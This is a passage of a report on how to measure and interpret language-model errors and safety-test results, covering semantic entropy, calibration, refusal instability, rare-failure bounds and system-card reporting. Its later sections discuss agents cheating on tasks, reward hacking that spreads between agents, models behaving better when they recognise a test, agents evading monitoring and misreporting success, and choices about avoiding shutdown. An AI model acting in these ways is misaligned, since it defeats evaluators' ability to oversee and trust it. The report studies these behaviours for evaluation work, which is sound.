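Disagreement can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature zero. They then ran two tests, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. One test used only self-consistent errors, and the other used only varying errors. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

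That failure follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have very low entropy, while some right answers vary, so the score tends to rate those right answers as more suspect. Methods that don't measure disagreement also did worse, which is more surprising. P(True) scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on varying errors, but between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Classifiers trained on hidden states also dropped, although they stayed well above chance.

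Tan and colleagues also counted both types of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors, so checking for disagreement would catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

Fifteen matching answers don't prove that a model would never answer differently. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will produce 15 matches in 46% of tests. Some errors in the study would probably have varied with more samples or a higher temperature.

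A model can also repeat an error about a fact that it states correctly elsewhere. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first selected questions that a model answered correctly in repeated samples. They then put each question in a longer prompt, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and the model got some of them wrong. They measured certainty with token probabilities or semantic entropy, and counted an error as "certain" if its certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were certain, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range of 9% to 43%.

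These errors were too systematic to be noise. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors that a Llama model made on trivia questions under two prompts. When they measured certainty by semantic entropy, 17% of the questions that appeared in either set of errors appeared in both, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen errors. The experiment also suggests that an evaluator can learn more by changing the wording than by sampling the same prompt again, because fifteen samples of the child's prompt may all give the same wrong answer, which a single sample of the plain question would contradict.

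A second model can help for a similar reason. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, then trained a classifier on the second model's hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a smaller Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. Most of the larger gain came from using a stronger model, since the classifier on Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 0.874. The smaller model's result is better evidence that the two models' signals complement each other, because its classifier scored only 0.813 alone.

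### Questions with several good answers

A question can have more than one reasonable answer. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a question that asks what mixing up the letters of a word is called. "Anagram" is right if the user means a word game, and "dyslexia" if the user means a reading difficulty. A model that alternates between the two answers has high semantic entropy even if it can answer both versions of the question.

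Ambiguous questions are common. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite earlier research that found ambiguity in more than half of a set of real search queries, and they estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous. In their tests, the error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions, but on highly ambiguous ones it was about the same whether entropy was low or high.

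Other studies differ on how much ambiguity impairs error detection. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that Tomov and colleagues (2025) found nearly random error detection on ambiguous questions, but that Yang and colleagues (2025) found entropy and agreement between answers still useful when questions had several answers. In *MAQA* (2024), AUROC fell much more on questions that ask for several answers than on ambiguous questions that each seem to require one. This may be because a model often settles on one reading of an ambiguous question, while a request to name a member of a large group gives it many equally good answers.

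Semantic entropy can't identify ambiguous questions by itself. On AmbigQA, a dataset that labels them, it distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B, while classifiers that used the model's hidden states reached 0.71 to 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that their error predictor improved, even on TriviaQA, when they gave it information about ambiguity.

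Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the question aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. One way to separate them is to write several clarified versions of the question and sample answers to each. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within each clarified version + entropy due to differences between versions

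*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this approach treats uncertainty within clarified versions of a question as epistemic and uncertainty between versions as aleatoric. Suppose a model answers "anagram" and "dyslexia" equally often, for a total entropy of 0.69 nats. If it always answers "anagram" when the question mentions a word game and "dyslexia" when it mentions reading, all 0.69 nats lie between versions, and the disagreement comes from the ambiguous question rather than missing knowledge. If it still gives each answer half the time after either clarification, all 0.69 nats lie within versions, and the model can't answer either version reliably.

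The split can mistake the model's errors for ambiguity in the question. If two clarified versions have the same correct answer but the model gets one of them wrong, its answers differ between versions, and the calculation counts the difference as ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) calls this "epistemic leakage" and argues for measuring the spread of possible interpretations without using the answers.

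### Training that narrows the range of answers

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that people or automatic checks prefer. This can make answers more uniform without making them more accurate. If a base model gives an answer 60% of the time and post-training rewards that answer, its share might rise to 95% without any new evidence that it is right.

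In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments, sampling 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and comparing the most common answer's vote share with its accuracy. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

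Comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model helps to locate the cause. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated. The third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (training to favour preferred answers over rejected ones), was significantly miscalibrated. Simhi and colleagues saw a similar change in another Mistral model. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

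Written reasoning also changes calibration, in a direction that depends on the model and the test. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had a modest vote share, as with model A. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school problems but overconfident on harder ones, so a correction that works for one test would worsen calibration on the other.

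Training can also widen the range of answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* trained models to word correct answers in several ways, which usually improved semantic entropy's ability to detect errors. For LLaMA3-8B, the best version raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.778 to 0.816. Diversity may not explain all of the gain. On the same trivia set, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0.732 to 0.803, while training it on varied wordings gave 0.805, although a combination of two diversity methods reached 0.839.

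### Languages with less training data

Models make more mistakes in languages that are rare in their training data, but the effect on error detection is smaller. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about the capitals of countries and regions, average accuracy was 77% in English, about 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. A detector trained on hidden states lost about 5 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) in Bengali and 9 in Urdu. Based on the study's ratios, semantic entropy's AUROC changed by about 10 points in Bengali and 12 in Urdu. Detectors based on hidden states did better than those based on sampling in every language, provided their training included that language.

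Even if a detector's AUROC stays the same, the answers it doesn't flag can become less reliable when the model's accuracy falls. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in both English and Urdu. In English, where 77% of all answers are right, about 93% of unflagged answers are right. In Urdu, where 26% of all answers are right, only about 58% of unflagged answers are. The detector distinguishes right answers from wrong ones equally well in both languages, but an Urdu speaker who trusts every unflagged answer would be wrong about six times as often as an English speaker who does the same.

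### Uncertainty about the world or a product of the settings

Researchers disagree about what the spread of answers measures, but Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to think it can reflect real uncertainty. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples on a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Making those answers less likely would improve the model's predictions of correct text. Training should already have made such a simple correction, as long as the model can estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. To test this condition, the researchers gave Qwen models a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers from the question alone. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated. The condition often fails when a model reasons before answering, because it can't predict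 its final answer until it has worked through the problem.

Kossen and colleagues' experiment with background passages supports this view as well, because semantic entropy fell once the model could read the answer.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that semantic entropy captures only the randomness of generation and misses the model's lack of knowledge. In some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all samples agreed. According to the paper, entropy would represent uncertainty only if the training data matched the real world and the model reproduced that data exactly. A model trained on text that repeats a popular misconception could reproduce the text perfectly and still be confidently wrong.

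Vote share also depends partly on sampling settings such as temperature. In the first section's example, the more likely of two tokens has a probability of 0.70 at a temperature of 1, but 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.60 at 2. If one-token answers of this kind are right 70% of the time, the vote share is calibrated only at a temperature of 1, even though the model is the same at all three temperatures.

Temperature has less effect on AUROC. With two possible answers, lowering it raises the more likely answer's share on every question but keeps the questions in the same order of disagreement. A small sample loses some of that order, however, because disagreement can't rank questions whose samples all agree. In this example, the chance that ten samples all agree rises from about 3% at a temperature of 1 to nearly 20% at 0.5.

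Disagreement among a model's sampled answers usually predicts errors better than chance, because training on text connects the spread of answers with the facts. Later training, the prompt and the temperature can all weaken that connection. High disagreement shows that the output is unsettled for a particular prompt and settings, so another request may well bring a different answer. The cause could be missing knowledge, an ambiguous question or software that failed to match equivalent answers. Low disagreement shows only that the output is stable. Checking whether a stable answer is true requires evidence from outside the samples, such as a reliable document, a calculation or a test.

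An evaluator can measure how well agreement among answers predicts correctness for a particular use. The test needs questions with known answers, like those users will ask, and the same model, prompt, language and temperature as in that use. The evaluator samples several answers to each question, groups the questions by the vote share of the most common answer, and calculates how often that answer is right in each group. If 100 questions get unanimous answers and 75 of those answers are right, the appropriate confidence in a unanimous answer is about 75%, with a standard error of 4.3 points.

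## Repeated sampling in safety evaluations

An occasional bad answer may be the most important result in a safety test, whereas evaluators measuring accuracy treat it as noise to be removed by averaging or majority vote. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times and supplies the instructions once, the person asking still gets them.

A majority vote hides occasional harmful answers. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time. A majority vote over five answers is a refusal 94% of the time, and a vote over hundreds of answers is practically always a refusal. Yet someone who sends the request five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

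An average counts the harmful answers but doesn't show how they are distributed across requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its limits on cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried one request 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If 8.5% of requests always got through and the rest never did, repeating a request would make no difference. Both cases have the same average, as models A and B did in the first section. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so an answered request doesn't necessarily lead to successful misuse.

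### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs once in 1,000 answers. The chance that it appears in none of 100 independent trials is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 1,000 trials, the chance is about 37%. A million uses would produce 1,000 cases on average.

An evaluator who sees no failures can calculate how high the failure rate could still be. If each trial fails with probability p, then N independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

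(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If N independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. For 100 clean trials the bound is 3%, which would still allow 30,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

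The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate could be far lower or even zero. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N. A single failure in N trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/N. The 3/N approximation is slightly too high when N is small. With 12 trials and no failures, it gives 25%, while solving the first equation exactly gives 22%.

NIST searched records of models attempting 40 exercises from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, for cases where the models had found solutions online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. Finding no cases in a single attempt at each of the 40 exercises puts an upper bound of about 7% on how often a model does this. NIST ran some models more times than others, and a zero is stronger evidence for the models it ran more.

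A run of zeros can also cause software that decides when to stop sampling to stop too early. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers a tool called optstop, which continues sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Ten answers without a failure show no variance, but they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. A stopping rule for rare failures therefore has to use an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the observed variance.

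The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which measures how often agents exploit flaws in their tasks, found that models with exploit rates near zero on standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. Thousands more exploit-free trials on the standard tasks would not have revealed this.

### Refusals that change from one answer to the next

Refusal tests commonly use one answer per request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) measured how much the result depends on which answer the evaluator gets. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 answers in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

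The flip rate is the share of requests whose five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

A flip rate can rise but not fall as the evaluator collects more answers, so these figures apply only to five answers per request. Over all 20 answers to each request, the average flip rate was 24.9%. Some of those flips were only between refusing and partly complying. The rate fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and counting it as refusal lowered the rate to 11.4%.

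The grader caused some of the flips. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, but the grader labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore came from the grader alone. For Llama, the grader was inconsistent on only one of 643 such sets.

Larsen also estimated how often a single answer would misclassify a request, using Llama 3.1 8B and a different grader. The error rate was about 7.5% with all temperatures combined, 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. These figures treat the most common label among all the answers to a request as correct. If a request received 12 refusals and 8 harmful answers, it counted as a refusal, and each harmful answer counted as an error. The 7.5% therefore measures how often one answer differs from the majority, which is not the figure needed to assess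 the risk of harm.

In the study, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13%. In at least half of those, the model complied so often that a user could expect a harmful answer within about two requests. A handful of samples would usually reveal these regular failures. Single samples and majority votes usually miss the cases where a model complied only once or twice in 20 answers.

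All four models are small, and Larsen leaves open whether larger or commercial models behave similarly. The requests were direct and undisguised. Stability also varied by type of harm. The least stable requests mostly asked for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what a model should do, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below the study's threshold for stability.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

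The rule of three treats each answer as pass or fail, so two tests of the same size with no failures always give the same bound. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. This is like the per-question success rate p, with the harmful behaviour in place of a right answer. An evaluator can estimate it from repeated samples or, if the behaviour is a specific output sentence, calculate it from token probabilities.

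Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme queries than a small test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. A test of 1,000 queries can measure Q(100) and give a rough value for Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) requires a forecast. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, these values follow a power law:

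−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behaviour. The form comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

Suppose Q(100) is 0.01% and Q(1,000) is 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, it reaches 5.18 at n = 10,000 and 3.89 at n = 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.56% and 2.1%. So even if no query in a test had more than about a 0.1% chance of failing, we would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to fail about once in 50 attempts.

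The method produces three forecasts. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high when every individual query looks safe. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and the aggregate risk is 63%.

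Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, it was that close 72% of the time.

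The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of more than 3,000. These large errors involved small probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, so it usually overestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

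The difference between the methods was larger for behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, and the simpler method's by a factor of 2,000 or more. For aggregate risk, their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would produce such answers more than half the time. Because token probabilities weren't enough for this test, it required at least a million sampled answers.

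In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. It did so under 100,000 different system prompts, the background instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test had made that choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The simpler method's error in those cases was 18 points.

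The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while popular services handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test queries and the simulated deployment queries from the same source. But people change their requests when a model refuses, and a forecast based on last month's queries can't account for that.

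### Frequency, possibility and reach

Safety evaluators may want to know how often a model does something, whether it can ever do it, or whether someone who keeps trying could get the model to succeed. Each question needs its own summary:

| Question | Suitable summary | What it means if no trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the behaviour occur? | Average rate per use on realistic tasks, with an interval | The rate is probably below 3/N |
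| Can it occur at all? | One confirmed case and its circumstances | It may still occur |
| Is a capability within reach of repeated attempts? | Chance of at least one success in k attempts, with k and the cost | It may need more attempts or better tools |

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. One well-documented case is enough to prove that such behaviour happens. But the list can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

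A low average success rate can still be serious when the capability is dangerous. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. A majority vote would record this as a failure, but if the true success rate is 20%, someone who can make ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. With only ten attempts, the interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 6% to 51%, so an attacker could need anywhere from 2 to about 18 attempts on average.

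*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, uses both kinds of summary. It gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once. The count of challenges solved at least once is closer to the limit of the model's ability, but it depends on the number of attempts. A challenge with a 5% success rate has a 23% chance of counting as solved after five attempts and a 92% chance after 50.

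False successes also distort results more when one success is enough to count a task as solved. If a model cheats in one of 50 attempts and the grader doesn't notice, the average rises by 2 points, but the task goes from unsolved to solved. This is a practical concern, since the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Someone should therefore read the transcript of any success that decides the result.

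### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

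Companies give agents many tasks and want to know how many will go wrong, so a rate per run is a suitable measure. At the rates found in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in about 80 of 10,000 similar tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon in about 800.

The average doesn't show where the 80 cases would occur. GPT-6.2 Astra could cheat in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating at 25 times the published rate. Separate results for each scenario would show how the cases are distributed.

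The precision of these rates depends on the number of runs. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and the average could only be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios must have more than one variant. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in four of 500 independent runs, the 95% interval for its rate would be about 0.3% to 2.0%, which includes GPT-6.2 Sol's rate. Chance could easily explain the gap between those two models but not the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

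Instructions and auditing methods can change a cheating rate more than sampling does. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. The paper also cites a NIST figure of 0.3% of Cybench logs, but the two audits used different methods and different denominators, since logs can include failed attempts. Telling the models not to cheat and warning them of the consequences reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

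Kouremetis also reports that four models cheated more after being told not to. The study covers 1,518 audited attempts, which equals 22 models times 23 tasks times three prompts, so each model apparently tried each task once with each prompt. The overall fall in cheating is based on hundreds of attempts per prompt, but a rise for a single model is based on only 23 per prompt and could be chance.

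### What 12 successes out of 12 establish

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network, and reported the results in December 2026. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

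A single success would have proved that the attack was possible, and 12 successes in 12 runs also show that it was reliable. The rule of three works for successes as well as failures, and its exact version gives a 95% lower bound of 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate. For GPT-6 Astra, the bound is 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. Excluding that run is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model's actions, but evaluators should always give the reason, because a model can also cause a crash.

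The two Astra models differ in time and cost per success, although their success counts don't distinguish them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. When a model almost always succeeds, time and cost show how accessible the capability is better than the success rate does.

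The results establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is much less capable than the Astra models on this network, but not that it can't succeed there. If Sol also made 12 attempts, a model with a 10% success rate would fail that many in a row 28% of the time, but would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Turning off safeguards makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but the success rate doesn't apply to the public version. All 12 runs also attacked the same network, so in this report's terms they are 12 answers to one question. The lower bound of 78% applies to that network, and the success rate on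 others could be quite different.

### Trials that are not independent

The rule of three requires independent trials, but trials in safety tests often aren't independent. Suppose an evaluator asks ten randomly chosen questions 100 times each and sees no failures. For each question, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. Pooling all 1,000 answers would give 0.3%, but that bound doesn't hold for new questions. If some questions always cause a failure, the evaluator had only ten chances to pick one, so up to 26% of all questions could still be of that kind.

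Agents that work together can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The influence persisted on a new problem with no record of other agents' work, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

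One early agent's cheating can affect the result for a whole network, so an evaluator should treat each network as one trial. If 30 separate networks of 256 agents ran without any cheating, the upper bound on the chance of cheating in a new network would be about 10%. Counting the 7,680 agents as separate trials would give an upper bound of 0.04% per agent, which is far too low. Repeated runs of one agent that keeps its memory between tasks should also count as one trial.

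People who test a model are another source of dependence. According to Gray Swan's public competition figures, participants broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Some of the others may have made few attempts, but the successful ones probably also reused what had worked. The 2.8% is therefore an average over people with very different chances of success, and the risk from one skilled person could be much higher.

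### Models that recognize a test

More samples can't correct for a model behaving differently in tests than in real use. Suppose a model recognizes that it is being tested in 90% of trials, always behaves well when it does, and otherwise fails at the same rate as in real use. Its failure rate in the test is then a tenth of its real rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% for the test, which corresponds to 1% in real use. If the model recognizes every test, no number of clean trials provides information about real use.

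Evaluators can look for this effect in a model's written reasoning. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a study of four models in 24 coding scenarios, reports that Claude Opus 4 remarked on whether it was being tested, and compares its cheating rates by what it wrote. This comparison can mislead, because a model may recognize a test without writing so, and the scenarios that seem artificial to it may also be the ones that most encourage cheating. Running the same task with and without the signs of a test would better separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of the scenario itself.

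Records of ordinary use avoid most of the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of them and severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.3 percentage points on either side, but sessions from the same user or project are probably related, so the true interval is wider. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the coding agents of Zhang's employer, Transluce, and other users may give their agents different work. Records of use also can't replace tests before release, because users have already encountered the failures by the time the records exist.

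## What evaluation reports disclose today and what they should state

To use the formulas in the earlier sections, a reader of a test result needs to know how many questions the test had, how often the model answered each one, how the evaluator combined the answers, and what the error bar covers. AI companies mostly put such details in system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. Between them, the two cards turn repeated answers into a score in at least four ways:

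| Safety test | Size | How the answers become a score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: election-related requests | 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts | Average |
| Anthropic: misuse of a coding agent | 61 harmful and 61 permitted prompts, 10 runs each | Average |
| Anthropic: misuse of an agent that operates a computer | 112 tasks | Average, over two settings for some models |
| Anthropic: influence campaigns | 2 scenarios, 8 runs at each of 3 difficulty levels | Median of the 8 runs at the hardest level |
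| Anthropic: prompt injection | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | At least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
| OpenAI: known jailbreaks | Fixed set of prompts | Average |
| OpenAI: jailbreaks over several turns | Up to n attempts | All n attempts must fail |
| OpenAI: prompt injection | Automated attacks | Average |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email, and hopes the agent obeys it.

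### Error margins and what they cover

On the harmful election requests, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.67% of the time, with a margin of ±0.66 points. The usual 95% formula gives about the same margin when one of 300 prompts fails, so the margin applies to new prompts of the same kind. The resulting range extends past 100%, while the Wilson interval, described in the section on error bars, would be 98.1% to 99.9%.

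The other models scored 100% on those requests, and Anthropic gives no margin for them. Readers could take the perfect scores as exact, although a model with a failure rate of about 1% could still pass all 300 prompts. Claude Opus 5's refusal rate on the harmless prompts was 0.17%, which is half a prompt in 300. Anthropic presumably collected more than one answer to at least some prompts, so the number of runs matters here too.

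For the coding-agent test, by contrast, Anthropic gives the number of runs but no margins. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the harmful requests and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. The 95% margin for Mythos 5.1 on new prompts would be about ±2 points if all the variance in its marks lay within prompts, and about ±7 if it all lay between prompts. The 6.7-point gap could therefore be clear or fairly weak evidence of a difference between the models. Anthropic has the ten marks for every prompt and could settle the question by adding a column for the margins.

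Sometimes the scores being compared come from different settings. On the computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% (96 of 112) and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Opus 5's figure averages results with and without written reasoning, while Mythos 5.1's includes only results with it, which may explain some of the gap.

Anthropic bolds the best score in each table and warns in the caption that the bolding ignores the margin of error. In longer conversations about elections, for example, Mythos 5's score of 93% (±5) is bold and Mythos 5.1's 90% (±5) is not. Many readers will look at the bold number and skip the caption, so it would be better to bold every score that can't be distinguished from the best.

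In the influence-campaign test, a version of the model with less safety training is asked to run a deceptive social media operation in a simulation. The median of eight runs is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth scores, so it doesn't show how good the best three runs were. Opus 5's median in one scenario was 23.5 out of 32, but three of its runs could have been perfect. Anthropic uses the test to judge whether a model is capable of such an operation, so the best runs matter at least as much as the middle ones. The report could list all eight scores on one line.

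The choice of summary hardly matters for Mythos 5.1 because its medians of 29.5 and 28.5 are near the maximum. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive for two other reasons, neither of which more runs would fix. The test no longer separates models at that level, and Claude simulated the targets, so the scores don't show how real people would react.

Error bars do not account for mistakes in how a test was set up. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because the original evaluation had been misconfigured. An error bar on the original score would have described how much results varied under the wrong configuration. OpenAI usefully lists the correction in a public change log. It also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, since its graders, policies and datasets change. Anyone comparing Astra's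 scores with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, therefore has to check whether the test stayed the same before asking whether the difference is statistically significant.

### Attempt counts in prompt-injection tests

Prompt-injection results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks used in public competitions. The scores are pass@k from the attacker's side:

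| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
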